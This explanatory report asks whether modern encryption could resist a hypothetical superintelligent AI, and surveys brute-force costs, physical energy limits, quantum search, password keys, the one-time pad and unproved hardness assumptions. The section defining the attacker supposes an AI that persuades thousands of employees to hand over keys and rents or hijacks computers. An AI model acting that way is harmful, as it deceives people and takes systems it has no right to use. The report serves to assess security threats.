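# Can Strong Encryption Withstand a Superintelligent Attacker?

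## What encryption protects and three measures of its strength

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The procedure that mixes the key with the data, called a cipher, is usually public, so secrecy depends entirely on the key. Banks, hospitals, messaging services and armies rely on a small number of ciphers.

People often explain why encrypted data is safe by saying that reading it without the key would take longer than the age of the sun, or of the universe, which is about three times as old. An early official version of this comparison came from William Crowell, then deputy director of the National Security Agency, the American agency that both makes and breaks codes. A Berkeley student had just won a contest by finding a 40-bit key (a key of 40 binary digits) with 250 workstations, and some people took this to mean that the police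 could do the same. In *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell*, Crowell (1997) told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that, with a 128-bit key, all 260 million personal computers in the world would need an average of 12 million times the age of the universe to break a single message. He was arguing that the police could not guess keys and would need lawful access to stored copies of them.

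*Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* (2026) brings the same comparison into the debate about AI, applying it to RSA-2048, a common form of public-key encryption. Both figures depend on the method of attack. Crowell's is the time needed to try keys one after another, and the RSA figure holds for factoring "with known methods". An attacker much better at mathematics than any human would look for a method that nobody knows yet, and one much better at programming or persuasion might not attempt the mathematics at all.

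### One visit to a bank's website

When a customer opens a bank's page in a browser, the browser and the bank's computer start with no shared secret, and strangers can record everything that passes between them.

Public-key encryption deals with that. The bank holds two related numbers, a public key that it gives to everyone and a private key that it keeps. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key opens it. In the simplest arrangement, the browser makes up a random number, locks it with the bank's public key and sends it over. The browser and the bank then share a secret that no eavesdropper has seen. Browsers now generally use fresh key pairs for each visit, so that someone who later steals the bank's long-term key cannot open messages recorded earlier. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, is the classic example of public-key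 encryption. Its public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Any computer can multiply the primes in an instant, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

A digital signature protects against a different risk, that the public key belongs to an impostor between the browser and the bank. The bank's computer signs its part of the opening exchange with a private key, and the browser checks the signature with the matching public key. A company that browser makers trust ties that public key to the bank's name by signing a certificate containing both. Crowell called this certification "the absolute foundation of trustworthy public key encryption".

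Symmetric encryption then protects the password, the balance and the payment orders in transit. Both ends feed the shared secret into a cipher such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt.

What an attacker gains depends on which part they break. Breaking AES lets them read the traffic directly. Breaking the public-key step reveals the shared secret, which lets them decrypt any session that was recorded. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, mentions the widespread belief that intelligence agencies are already storing traffic to decrypt once such a break is possible. Forging signatures would let the attacker impersonate the bank from then on, but not decrypt old recordings.

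### Three costs that people call strength

Cryptographers measure the number of basic operations an attack takes and write it as a power of two. A security level of 128 bits means about 2^128 operations, but that number depends on which attack is being measured.

The simplest attack is exhaustive search: trying every possible key until one works. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. Then there is the cost of the best attack that anyone has found so far. Call that the cipher's cryptanalytic hardness. Computational hardness is the least work that any algorithm, known or unknown, would need to break the cipher when the key is random. (The randomness matters. If the key were fixed in advance, a program with that key already written into it would win at once.)

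These costs always stand in the same order:

computational hardness ≤ cryptanalytic hardness ≤ cost of exhaustive search

Exhaustive search is a known attack, so the best known attack takes no more computation than exhaustive search. The best possible attack takes no more than the best known one, because every known attack is possible.

The gap between exhaustive search and the best known attack varies widely between ciphers, as figures in *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* show. For AES with a 128-bit key, exhaustive search takes up to 2^128 trials, and no known attack is meaningfully faster. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a public-key method built on arithmetic with points on a curve, commonly has about 2^256 possible keys, but the Pollard's rho algorithm finds the right one in about 2^128 operations. For RSA-2048, trying every candidate prime would take more than 2^1,000 steps, while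 standards bodies estimate that the best known attack takes around 2^112. Nobody knows the computational hardness of any of these ciphers.

"Cryptanalytic hardness" and "computational hardness" are not a standard pair of terms. Writers use "hardness" for either quantity, which makes arguments about AI ambiguous. For example, "no AI can overcome the hardness of factoring" is true by definition if hardness means the least possible work. If it means the work that the best published method needs, the claim is a prediction that no AI will find a faster method, and it could turn out false next year.

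More intelligence can lower cryptanalytic hardness, which depends on what people and machines have discovered, but not computational hardness, which is mathematically fixed. In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, a user called Doge Protocol (2023) asked a public mailing list whether AI might learn to break ciphers. The list covers post-quantum cryptography, the design of ciphers for ordinary computers that should also resist quantum computers. Bas Westerbaan, who works on cryptography at the internet company Cloudflare, replied that designers hope breaking a cipher takes some minimum effort, and that they have misjudged that effort before because they did not know certain tricks. But he added that a much faster method may not exist for a given problem, "and then even future AI won't make a difference".

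A discovery can therefore lower a scheme's cryptanalytic hardness without changing its computational hardness. For example, HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, lost cryptanalytic hardness in 2026 when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on it. Bruce Schneier explains in *Quantum Computing and Cryptography* that cryptographers find new tricks all the time and therefore choose keys longer than strictly necessary.

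Computational hardness depends on which operations a machine can perform, and a quantum computer can perform some that an ordinary computer cannot. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could efficiently factor the numbers used in RSA. His discovery reduced the known amount of computation needed to break RSA, but only for someone with such a machine, and nobody has one yet.

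### What an unbroken cipher leaves open

The bank's page has to be readable at both ends to be useful. The phone and the bank's computer are endpoints, and so are the people using them. A malicious program on the phone can read the same balance the customer sees.

In 2025, senior officials of the Trump administration used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to discuss an attack on the Houthis, and someone added a journalist to the group by mistake. The journalist could read the messages without breaking the encryption because the app, working properly, decrypted them for every member of the group. *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog about the theory of computation, notes that people worried afterwards about compromised phones and human error, and hardly ever about the cipher.

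Encryption also does not ensure that a message arrives. An attacker who cannot read the traffic on a line can still cut the line, jam it or flood the receiving computer with junk requests until it stops answering, which is called denial of service. In 2010 Schneier listed denial of service, identity theft, viruses and the penetration of networks among the network problems that cryptography is "singularly ill-suited" to solve. Blocking a bank's line causes an outage, but blocking a military order might achieve everything the attacker wanted.

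### The attacker

In this report, a superintelligent attacker is a hypothetical AI far better than any human expert at mathematics, programming and persuasion. The definition includes persuasion because people hold encryption keys and can be persuaded to hand them over. *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*, by the software developer maraoz, also lists social skills and scientific creativity among a superintelligence's abilities.

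A superintelligent attacker starts with the cipher's published design and recordings of the encrypted traffic, but not the key. It may discover any possible algorithm. It may also search source code for flaws around the clock, talk to thousands of employees at once, and rent, buy or hijack computers. If a large quantum computer is physically possible and industry can build one, the attacker may use that too.

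The attacker must still obey logic and physics. If even the most efficient possible attack takes 2^128 operations, the attacker has to perform that many, which takes time and energy. It also cannot pick up a signal that never reaches a sensor. maraoz goes too far in writing that a superintelligent system could solve any problem people put to it "given enough time", because whether an attacker would have enough time to break encryption is the point in dispute. According to an essay on the security-law site Lawfare, the most common mistake people make about AI is underrating it, and the second most common is imagining godlike systems to which nothing is too difficult. One of the essay's examples is submarine detection, where even better sensors are limited by how little usable sound gets through churning seawater.

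### Where people disagree

Some hold that the mathematics of encryption would stop an AI attacker. *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* makes this case at length and calls the idea of an AI spotting a hidden pattern in AES or RSA "a category error". The argument is that an AI is a program on an ordinary computer, with the same limits as any other program, and that good ciphers produce output that looks like noise, so a learning system has nothing to learn from.

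Two cryptographers made more specific versions of the argument in Doge Protocol's thread in February 2025. Both had in mind Learning With Errors, the problem beneath much post-quantum encryption, which is to solve a large system of linear equations after someone has added a small random error to each one. Daniel Apon contrasted it with planning the shortest tour of London's pubs. That routing problem is hard in the worst case, but real instances are easy because nobody placed the pubs to defeat route-planning methods. Cryptographers deliberately pick instances that defeat such methods. Sophie Schmieg, an engineer at Google, noted that neural networks improve by small steps in a space with ordinary distances, whereas Learning With Errors is closely related to number systems in which "near" means something quite different. She wrote that a hidden connection between the two would be "extremely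 surprising" and that larger parameters could probably restore security.

These are good reasons to doubt that a neural network trained on a cipher's output will learn to undo it. They apply much less to an AI that reads the literature and invents an algorithm, as a mathematician would. Mike Ounsworth, of the security company Entrust, distinguished the two cases in the same thread in 2023. He was sceptical that machine learning could break modern ciphers directly, but he expected AI-assisted research to speed up the discovery of better ways to factor numbers and to attack lattices, the grids of points on which many post-quantum ciphers rest. He did not think the results would overturn existing security proofs. Even *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* concedes that the strength of these ciphers is unproven and that a mathematical breakthrough could undermine it. The first position therefore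 assumes that the best known attacks are already close to the best possible.

AI Frontiers argues that public-key encryption may be vulnerable to a superintelligent attacker. Only a few highly structured problems let two strangers agree on a secret in public, and that structure may also help an eavesdropper. The essay expects AI to be good at searching for attacks because each attempt either recovers the key or fails. AI companies use the same kind of clear success signal to train models in mathematics and programming. Trainers can also start with weakened ciphers and strengthen them step by step. Decades of human scrutiny have also involved relatively few people. The main archive for cryptographic research received around 2,300 papers in 2025, from which the essay infers a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred on any one branch of post-quantum work.

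The training argument is weaker for full-strength ciphers. Nobody can run an attack that takes 2^100 operations to check that it recovers a key, so a claim to have cut a cipher's strength from 2^128 to 2^100 needs a proof, or tests on smaller versions and some trust in the extrapolation. Extra labour will also find a fast algorithm only if one exists. However, the essay has a fallback argument that needs no general breakthrough. Replacing a cipher across the internet has taken 10 to 20 years, according to an estimate the essay cites from the American standards agency NIST, so a steady run of attacks on individual ciphers could make public-key encryption unusable in practice.

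It does not extend the warning to symmetric ciphers, and quotes Schneier's remark that they are "so much nonlinear muddle" that he cannot imagine even mathematically gifted aliens breaking them all. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson makes a similar case for hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint that nobody knows how to reverse. He says in the Blockworks newsletter piece *Can blockchains save the internet?* (2026) that the whole point of hash functions is that "they have no structure".

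The third position is that the mathematics hardly matters, because an attacker can steal the key or read the data before anyone encrypts it. Schneier is again the best-known proponent. He thinks the mathematics favours the defender, since an extra bit of key adds almost no work for the defender and doubles the attacker's search. "However, math has no agency," he wrote in 2016. Somebody has to turn it into software, which depends on an operating system, hardware, a network and users, and each layer brings its own flaws. He repeated the argument in June 2026 in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, adding that AI "isn't advancing cryptography" but has shown superhuman skill at finding and exploiting faults in software. The HAWK attack soon made the first claim outdated, but the claim about software does not depend on it. He also expects AI to become good at writing repairs, and says it is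 unclear whether attackers or defenders will come out ahead.

Crowell had said much the same in 1997, in the same statement as the figure of 12 million ages of the universe. He told the subcommittee that a good algorithm gets you "perhaps 5% of the way there", and that without trustworthy arrangements for issuing and guarding keys, it is like a bank vault door on a cardboard box. He had an interest in making this argument, because the arrangements he wanted would have kept spare keys where the police could get them. Thieves could also have targeted those spare keys.

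## How long it takes to try every key

The search time is the number of keys an attacker must try divided by the number it can try each second. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. On average, the attacker finds the right one halfway through, after 1.7 × 10^38 guesses. At 10^18 guesses a second, that takes 1.7 × 10^20 seconds, or about 5 trillion years, which is over a thousand times the sun's age of 4.6 billion years. A 256-bit key would take about 2 × 10^51 years at the same rate.

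The estimated time depends heavily on the assumed speed, and writers choose very different speeds. *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* assumes 10^9 guesses a second and gets 5 × 10^21 years for a 128-bit key. Crowell's figure of 12 million times the age of the universe implies that his 260 million personal computers together made roughly 3 × 10^13 guesses a second.

| Key length | Average search at 10^18 guesses a second | Average search at 10^21 guesses a second |
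|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 0.04 seconds | 0.00004 seconds |
| 80 bits | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| 128 bits | 5.4 trillion years | 5.4 billion years |
| 256 bits | 2 × 10^51 years | 2 × 10^48 years |

So the claim is false for an 80-bit key, which lasts about a week at the lower speed. For a 128-bit key, it holds only if the attacker makes fewer than about 1.2 × 10^21 guesses a second, and existing machines already run at close to that rate. Bitcoin miners compete by computing hashes, and Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026) put their combined rate in October 2026 at more than 10^21 hashes a second. Mining chips cannot test AES keys, but someone could build AES chips in similar numbers. *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* estimates that searching all 128-bit keys at the whole network's capacity would take about 9 billion years. The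 average search would take half that, slightly less than the sun's age.

Finding an AES-128 key by brute force within ten years would take about 5 × 10^29 guesses a second, some 500 million times the bitcoin network's rate. The defender can also switch to AES-256, whose extra 128 bits multiply the attacker's search by 3.4 × 10^38. *The Doghouse* (Schneier, 2009) estimates that AES-256 runs about 40% slower than AES-128.

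### The search for a DES key

Exhaustive search has already defeated one government standard. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the United States adopted in 1977 for unclassified communications, uses 56-bit keys, so there are about 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys. In the 1990s American officials claimed that governments could not decrypt DES, or that decrypting a single message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine to disprove this. In July 1998 EFF announced that it had found the key in a public contest after 56 hours. The machine had taken less than a year to build and cost under $250,000.

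An ordinary personal computer controlled a large array of custom chips. According to Rambus' *des key search*, the chips held over 37,000 search units, each of which ran a quick test on its share of the keys. The personal computer then ran a stricter test on the keys that passed. An attacker always needs some way to test keys, because decrypting with a wrong key also produces output, and only the right key's output makes sense.

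The machine tried more than 88 billion keys a second, so in 56 hours it covered about a quarter of the possible keys. At that speed, a search takes nearly five days on average. The decrypted message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys." Six months later, EFF and a worldwide team reached 240 billion keys a second and found another DES key in just under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

EFF's 1998 machine would have needed about 6 × 10^19 years to find a 128-bit key. Hardware is far faster now, but each doubling of speed offsets only one bit of key length. The bitcoin network, at vastly greater expense, runs about ten billion times as fast as EFF's machine, which offsets about 33 bits.

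### The energy cost of guessing

A superintelligent attacker might design much better chips than people can, so a limit that holds for any chip would be more useful than a forecast of speeds. The physicist Rolf Landauer found such a limit for erasing information. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1. The cell then no longer shows which value it held, and that lost distinction has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings, which means heat. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

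If each guess erases just one bit, trying all 2^128 keys takes about 10^18 joules, or 270 terawatt-hours. Thirty large power stations produce that much in a year. Trying all 2^256 keys takes 3.3 × 10^56 joules, and the sun would have to shine for more than 10^22 years to supply it.

A large country could therefore supply the minimum energy needed to search for a 128-bit key. A real search would use far more, since testing one AES key takes many operations and today's chips give off much more heat per operation than Landauer's minimum. The programmer Hal Finney tried to work out what a very good machine would need. Jerry Leichter had argued on a cryptography mailing list that physical limits would stop anyone from even listing every key within a century, at key lengths not much above 128 bits. Finney (2009) replied in *Ultimate limits to computation* with a design he had first posted in 2004.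 It used a hypothetical processor from Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, 400 nanometres across, that runs a billion instructions a second on 60 billionths of a watt.

Finney allowed about a thousand instructions per guess and assumed 10^25 of Drexler's processors, which would fit in a cube 220 metres on a side. He calculated with rounded figures that they would try every 128-bit key in four months, though without the rounding it is about 13 months. The processors would draw four times the power that the Earth receives from the sun, so he proposed scattering them over a solar collector with four times the Earth's area, which robots would assemble from asteroids. He thought this might be possible within 50 years, and called 128 bits "big but not that big". Nobody has built Drexler's processor, and the collector would be hard to hide. If the design is sound, the laws of physics allow the search,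 and a 128-bit key is safe from it only because of the limits on what industry can build.

For 256-bit keys, people usually cite an argument that Schneier published in 1996 and reprinted in 2009. He imagined an ideal computer running at 3.2 kelvins, his figure for the background temperature of the universe, because running it any colder would take extra energy for cooling. With a year of the sun's output, it could run a 187-bit counter through all its values. With 32 years' output, it could do the same with a 192-bit counter, and with the energy of a typical supernova, a 219-bit counter. The counting would use all of this energy, leaving none to test the keys. Schneier concluded that no computer made of matter and taking up space could ever search all the 256-bit keys.

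### Computers that erase nothing

There is a hole in this argument, and people on the cypherpunks mailing list noticed it the year he published it. A reader named Jack Mott had calculated that a 256-bit search would take the energy of 509,485,193 supernovas, and asked whether there was any way around that. The reply, *Re: key bit lengths* (1996), pointed to reversible computing. Ian Goldberg (2001), in *Re: septillion operations per second*, was blunter and said that Schneier's explanation "isn't correct". (Goldberg was the Berkeley student who had found the 40-bit key in 1997.)

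Landauer's limit sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing information, but a computer doesn't have to erase any. A reversible computer keeps enough information at every step to run that step backwards. It can test a key, note whether it worked, run the test in reverse until its memory is blank again, and go on to the next key. In principle, the heat per guess can then be as low as the designer likes. The objection is correct, and Schneier was wrong to call his figures "the maximums that thermodynamics will allow". In the comments under the 2009 reprint, he said he would be happy for someone to update the physics.

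However, a reversible machine still has to make all the guesses, and quantum mechanics limits how fast it can make them. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (Riedinger, 2026), a preprint by a physicist at the University of Hamburg, cites the Margolus–Levitin theorem. Under this theorem, a system that switches between two fully distinct states in a time δ*t* needs an average energy of at least *h*/4δ*t*, where *h* is Planck's constant. The machine has to hold that energy even if it wastes none of it. Trying every 256-bit key in one year therefore takes at least 6 × 10^35 joules, about 50 years of the sun's output. That is much less than the minimum under Landauer's limit, but still absurd. For 128-bit keys the minimum is about two thousandths of a joule, which is no obstacle, so the defender has to rely on nobody having built a large reversible computer.

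### Quantum search

A quantum computer works reversibly by nature, and it also needs fewer steps to find a key because it can run Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996. The algorithm finds one item among *N* in about (π/4)√*N* steps, while an ordinary search needs *N*/2 on average.

The quantum computer starts in a state that combines all the possible keys, each with the same small weight, or amplitude. In each step, it first runs the cipher on the whole combination and reverses the sign of the weight on the key that fits a known message. It then reflects every weight about the average, which makes the marked key's weight slightly larger and the others slightly smaller. After enough steps, nearly all the weight is on the right key, and reading out the machine's state will almost certainly reveal it. This takes about 2^64 steps for a 128-bit key and about 2^128 for a 256-bit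 key. Shor's algorithm, the quantum threat to RSA, achieves a much larger speedup by exploiting RSA's mathematical structure, and cryptographers believe it does not work on AES.

The common rule that quantum computers halve the length of a key is misleading. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) apply it in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, for example, when they give AES-128 only 64 bits of security against a quantum computer. Sarah D. and Peter C. (2024), writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *On the practical cost of Grover for AES key recovery*, explain that the square-root gain from Grover's algorithm is in the number of queries, meaning runs of the cipher. Each run may take far more resources on a quantum computer than on an ordinary chip. More importantly, the runs must happen one after another, because each step builds on the weight that the previous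 step gave the correct key.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compares splitting an ordinary search among many processors with splitting a Grover search. An ordinary search that would take one processor 3,000 years takes 65,536 processors about 16 days, and the total work stays the same. If 65,536 quantum computers split a Grover search for a 128-bit key, each has 2^112 keys to cover and needs about 2^56 steps, instead of the 2^64 that one computer would need. They finish only 256 times sooner, and the total work rises from 2^64 to 2^72 steps. Christof Zalka proved in 1997 that no way of splitting the search is more efficient.

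In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, Valsorda estimates the size of a real attack on AES-128. He assumes a quantum computer that performs one basic operation, or gate, every microsecond and runs for ten years without a fault. The most efficient AES circuit he could find needs 724 logical qubits (error-corrected quantum bits, each made from many physical ones). The attacker would need 140 trillion of these circuits, all running for the full ten years. The total size of the attack is about 2^104.5, compared with 2^26 gates in a recent estimate for a Shor attack on elliptic curves.

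NIST reached a similar view by capping how many gates can run in sequence. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) gives NIST's estimate for breaking AES-128 as 2^170 gates divided by the cap, and a later estimate by Jaques and colleagues as about 2^157 divided by the cap. The later estimate comes to 2^93 gates with a cap of 2^64, or 2^117 with a cap of 2^40. NIST puts an ordinary search at 2^143 gates, so a quantum computer would need far fewer gates, but they are likely to be slower and far more expensive. NIST thinks Grover's algorithm will quite likely give "little or no advantage" against AES, and the German security agency BSI still recommends AES-128 for new systems.

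These estimates are for machines that people can imagine building, and a superintelligent attacker might build better ones. Valsorda argues that little in his formula can improve, because the AES circuit accounts for only 17 of the 104.5 bits. But the microsecond per gate is also an assumption, and the number of circuits needed falls with the square of the gate speed. If gates ran a thousand times faster, 140 million circuits would be enough.

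Riedinger ignored engineering limits and asked how much energy the best conceivable quantum search would need. He found that the energy multiplied by the running time must be at least about *ħ*√(2^*n*), where *n* is the number of bits in the key and *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Because *ħ* is so small, the bound allows very fast searches. A machine with a 6.5-kilowatt supply could find a 128-bit key in under a nanosecond, and one with 65 megawatts, the supply of a large data centre, could find a 256-bit key in less than a tenth of a second. He calculates that a key must be about three times as long, rather than twice, to be as safe from an ideal quantum machine as the shorter key is from an ordinary one. A key would need about 830 bits to be out of reach of a machine using all the matter within the cosmic horizon.

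Those machines exist only as equations. Riedinger replaces the sequence of gates with a single physical system that evolves towards the right key on its own, and he assumes that someone can supply a system whose energy depends on the key in the required way. Nobody knows how to do that for AES, so his result is not a prediction that 256-bit keys will be broken. But it means that Schneier's 2009 remark that "even a mythical quantum computer" could not search that many keys is a judgement about engineering. Finney had already allowed for this exception when he called 256-bit keys impossible to search unless his whole machine could run as one enormous quantum computer.

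### Keys made from passwords

These figures assume that the key is random. The keys that protect disks, files and backups are often derived from a password instead. Software uses a public function to turn the password into 128 or 256 bits. The result looks like any other key, but only a tiny fraction of the possible keys correspond to a password anyone would use, and the attacker can try only those.

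There are about 209 billion (26^8) passwords of eight random lowercase letters, so a key made from one has fewer than 38 effective bits, however long the key is. At 88 billion guesses a second, the speed of EFF's machine in 1998, an attacker could try them all in 2.4 seconds. Most people choose weaker passwords. Someone who picks one of 50,000 common words and adds two digits is choosing among 5 million possibilities, or about 22 bits.

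Designers can make every guess slower by repeating the function. A million repetitions add about 20 bits of work, and the attack on eight random letters then takes 27 days. The attacker still finds the word with two digits within a minute. A website can also lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but that does not help once the attacker has a copy of the encrypted file and can guess on its own machines.

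It takes 28 random lowercase letters to match the strength of a random 128-bit key. David Schwartz, a reader of Schneier's 2009 post, recalled usability tests in which people could manage 128 bits "without too much prodding and torture", but hardly ever 256. He gave no figures, and phrases people know by heart are usually easier to guess than their length suggests.

### Long keys and short cuts

Schneier reprinted his energy argument to make fun of Crypteto, an encryption product whose makers advertised a 49,152-bit key. None of the physical limits in dispute here comes close to allowing a search of that many keys. But a key too long to search is no reason to trust the product because, as Schneier wrote in the same post, the whole point of cryptanalysis is to find shortcuts.

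The time needed to try every key measures resistance to only one method of attack. The newspaper puzzle in which every letter stands for another letter has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, which makes it an 88-bit cipher. At 10^18 guesses a second, finding the key by trying them all would take about six years, yet people solve the puzzle quickly by looking for common letters and short words. Experts have been misled in the same way by larger numbers. An early estimate for RSA-129, a factoring puzzle, was quadrillions of years, but it was solved in 17. The estimate of 5 trillion years for a 128-bit AES key also assumes that the attacker tries keys one by one. Faster machines would shorten that time by a predictable amount, but a mathematical discovery could shorten it by any amount, and only a proof could rule out such a discovery.

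## What is proved about secure codes and what is only assumed

One cipher, the one-time pad, has been proved secure. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, set out the theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). His result holds even against an attacker with unlimited intelligence and computing power.

### The one-time pad

A one-time pad is a string of random letters or bits that the sender and the receiver share in advance. To encrypt, the sender adds each letter of the pad to a letter of the message, counting A as 0 and Z as 25 and going back to A after Z. If the message is ATTACK and the pad is XMQBRF, the result is XFJBTP. The receiver subtracts the pad to get ATTACK back.

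An eavesdropper who records XFJBTP can try all 309 million six-letter pads in a moment. The pad UBEXGM gives DEFEND, and GBQTCL gives RETIRE. Each six-letter string comes from exactly one pad, so the search returns every possible string without showing which one was sent. By contrast, EFF's search for a DES key worked because only one key gave a sensible message.

Virtual Labs' *Vernam Cipher and Perfect secrecy* gives Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy as

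P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m)

for every message *m* and every ciphertext *c*. In words, seeing the encrypted text leaves the odds of each message where they were. Say the eavesdropper already thought that ATTACK had a 70% chance, DEFEND 20% and RETIRE 10%. Each of these messages turns into XFJBTP under exactly one pad, so each had the same 1 in 309 million chance of producing it. Multiplying all three odds by the same number doesn't change their proportions, and the eavesdropper is left with 70, 20 and 10. More computing power would not help, because there is nothing to compute.

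The eavesdropper still learns that someone sent six letters, and when. An attacker who controls the line can also change the message. If the attacker guesses that it says ATTACK, they can add the difference between ATTACK and DEFEND to the encrypted message, letter by letter, and the receiver will read DEFEND. The two parties can detect this with a check value made from additional secret random bits, and that method has its own proof.

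Shannon showed that every cipher with perfect secrecy, including the one-time pad, needs a key at least as long as the message. If there are fewer keys than possible messages, an attacker who tries every key can rule out the messages that never appear. For a one-megabyte file encrypted with a 128-bit key, trying every key produces at most 2^128 of the 2^8,000,000 possible files, and almost certainly only one of those makes sense. A recording of AES traffic therefore usually contains enough information to identify the message, and users rely on the amount of computation needed to extract it.

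The pad must also be random. If a program generates it from a short starting number, the attacker can search for that number. The pad must be used only once, because subtracting two messages encrypted with the same pad cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the original messages. This is how American codebreakers read some Soviet traffic in the 1940s.

Finally, someone has to deliver the pad in secret. A bank and its customer would have to exchange in advance one random bit for every bit of message they would ever send each other. Schneier (2018), in *Cryptography after the Aliens Land*, writes that pads replace the easy problem of designing an algorithm with the much harder problems of managing keys and physically guarding them, and that pads are unusable outside niche applications.

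### Why nobody has proved AES or RSA secure

Ciphers with short keys need a different kind of proof, one showing that finding the message takes too much work. Nobody has such a proof for AES, RSA or any lattice scheme, and the reason involves the best-known open question in computer science, whether P equals NP.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding a key is an NP problem, because anyone with a known message and its encryption can quickly check a proposed key. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether P equals NP has been an open question since 1971. If they are equal, every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

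One-way functions connect this question to encryption. A function *f* is one-way if a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time but cannot reverse it in the following sense. When a polynomial-time algorithm is given only *f*(*x*) for a random *n*-bit input *x*, it has a negligible chance of finding an input with that value, even if it can make random choices. A chance is negligible if, for every positive integer *k*, it is smaller than 1/*n*ᵏ once *n* is large enough.

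Any secure cipher with a short key contains a one-way function. In a symmetric cipher, it is the function that turns a key into the encryption of one fixed, long message. Anyone who could reverse it could work out the key from a single known message. In RSA, it is the function that turns the owner's random choices into the public key. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Russell Impagliazzo, 1995) cites a proof, published by Impagliazzo and Michael Luby in 1989, that many cryptographic tasks are impossible without one-way functions.

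If P equals NP, there are no one-way functions. Kabanets and Andrews (2011) give the argument in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*. Reversing *f* on an output *y* means finding an *x* with *f*(*x*) = *y*. Checking a candidate is quick, so if P equals NP, finding one is quick too. A proof that RSA or a lattice scheme is secure would therefore also prove that P differs from NP.

Such a proof is difficult because it has to cover every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has imagined. A recent article claimed that satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions, requires something close to exhaustive search, which would have proved that P and NP are different. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the argument rests on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for the problem,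 and so falls far short of a proof.

P and NP describe how work grows as problems get larger, but AES-128 has a fixed key length. A useful proof for AES-128 would show, for example, that no circuit with fewer than 2^100 gates can find the key. For decades, the best proofs of this kind for explicitly defined functions showed only that an unrestricted circuit needs a few times as many gates as input bits. Even if P were proved equal to NP, AES-128 might remain secure. An algorithm that takes *n*^100 steps is polynomial, but for *n* = 128 that is 2^700 steps, far more than trying every key would take.

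### The knapsack cipher

Even a proof that P differs from NP would not show that encryption is secure. It would show only that some NP problems have no algorithm that is fast on every instance, while a cipher needs nearly all of its keys to be hard to find. One of the first public-key ciphers was based on a problem believed to be hard in the worst case, but it was broken because the instances it used were easy to solve.

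The cipher used the knapsack problem, which is to find the weights in a given list that add up to exactly a given total. The problem is NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. The fastest general method Odlyzko knew of when he wrote *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* splits the list in half, computes every sum that each half can make, and looks for a sum from each half that together equal the total. This takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps for *n* weights.

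In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman turned the knapsack problem into a cipher. The owner starts with secret weights that each exceed the sum of all the earlier ones, such as 2, 3, 7, 15 and 31. It is easy to find which of these weights add up to a given total. If the total is 24, the 31 is too big, and the 15 must be included because the smaller weights add up to only 12. That leaves 9, so the 7 must be included, and then the 2.

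To hide the pattern, the owner multiplies each weight by a secret number, say 17, and keeps the remainder after dividing by another, say 61. The results, 34, 51, 58, 11 and 39, are the public key. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, anyone can add the first, third and fourth public weights and send the total, 103. The owner multiplies 103 by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and divides by 61. The remainder is 24, the easy total from before, from which the owner recovers the bits. An eavesdropper has only the public weights and 103, and apparently faces a general knapsack problem. With about 100 weights, according to Odlyzko, the cipher could run more than 100 times as fast as RSA.

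Adi Shamir announced an attack in 1982 and described it in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem* (1983). It uses a pattern that the easy weights leave in the public ones. In the example, 34 × 18 is 10 × 61 plus the small secret weight 2, and 51 × 18 is 15 × 61 plus the small secret weight 3. The fractions 10/34 and 15/51 are therefore both close to 18/61. The attacker doesn't know 10, 15 or 18/61, but can look for whole-number numerators that make the fractions over 34 and 51 nearly equal. In a real key, the public weights have about 200 bits, and the fractions agree so closely that usually only one set of numerators fits.

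Hendrik Lenstra had recently found a polynomial-time method for problems of this type with a fixed number of unknowns, and Shamir's attack needed only a few unknowns. The solution gives the attacker an approximate value for 18/61. Any multiplier and modulus with nearly that ratio turn the public weights back into an easy knapsack, so the attacker does not need to find the owner's original numbers.

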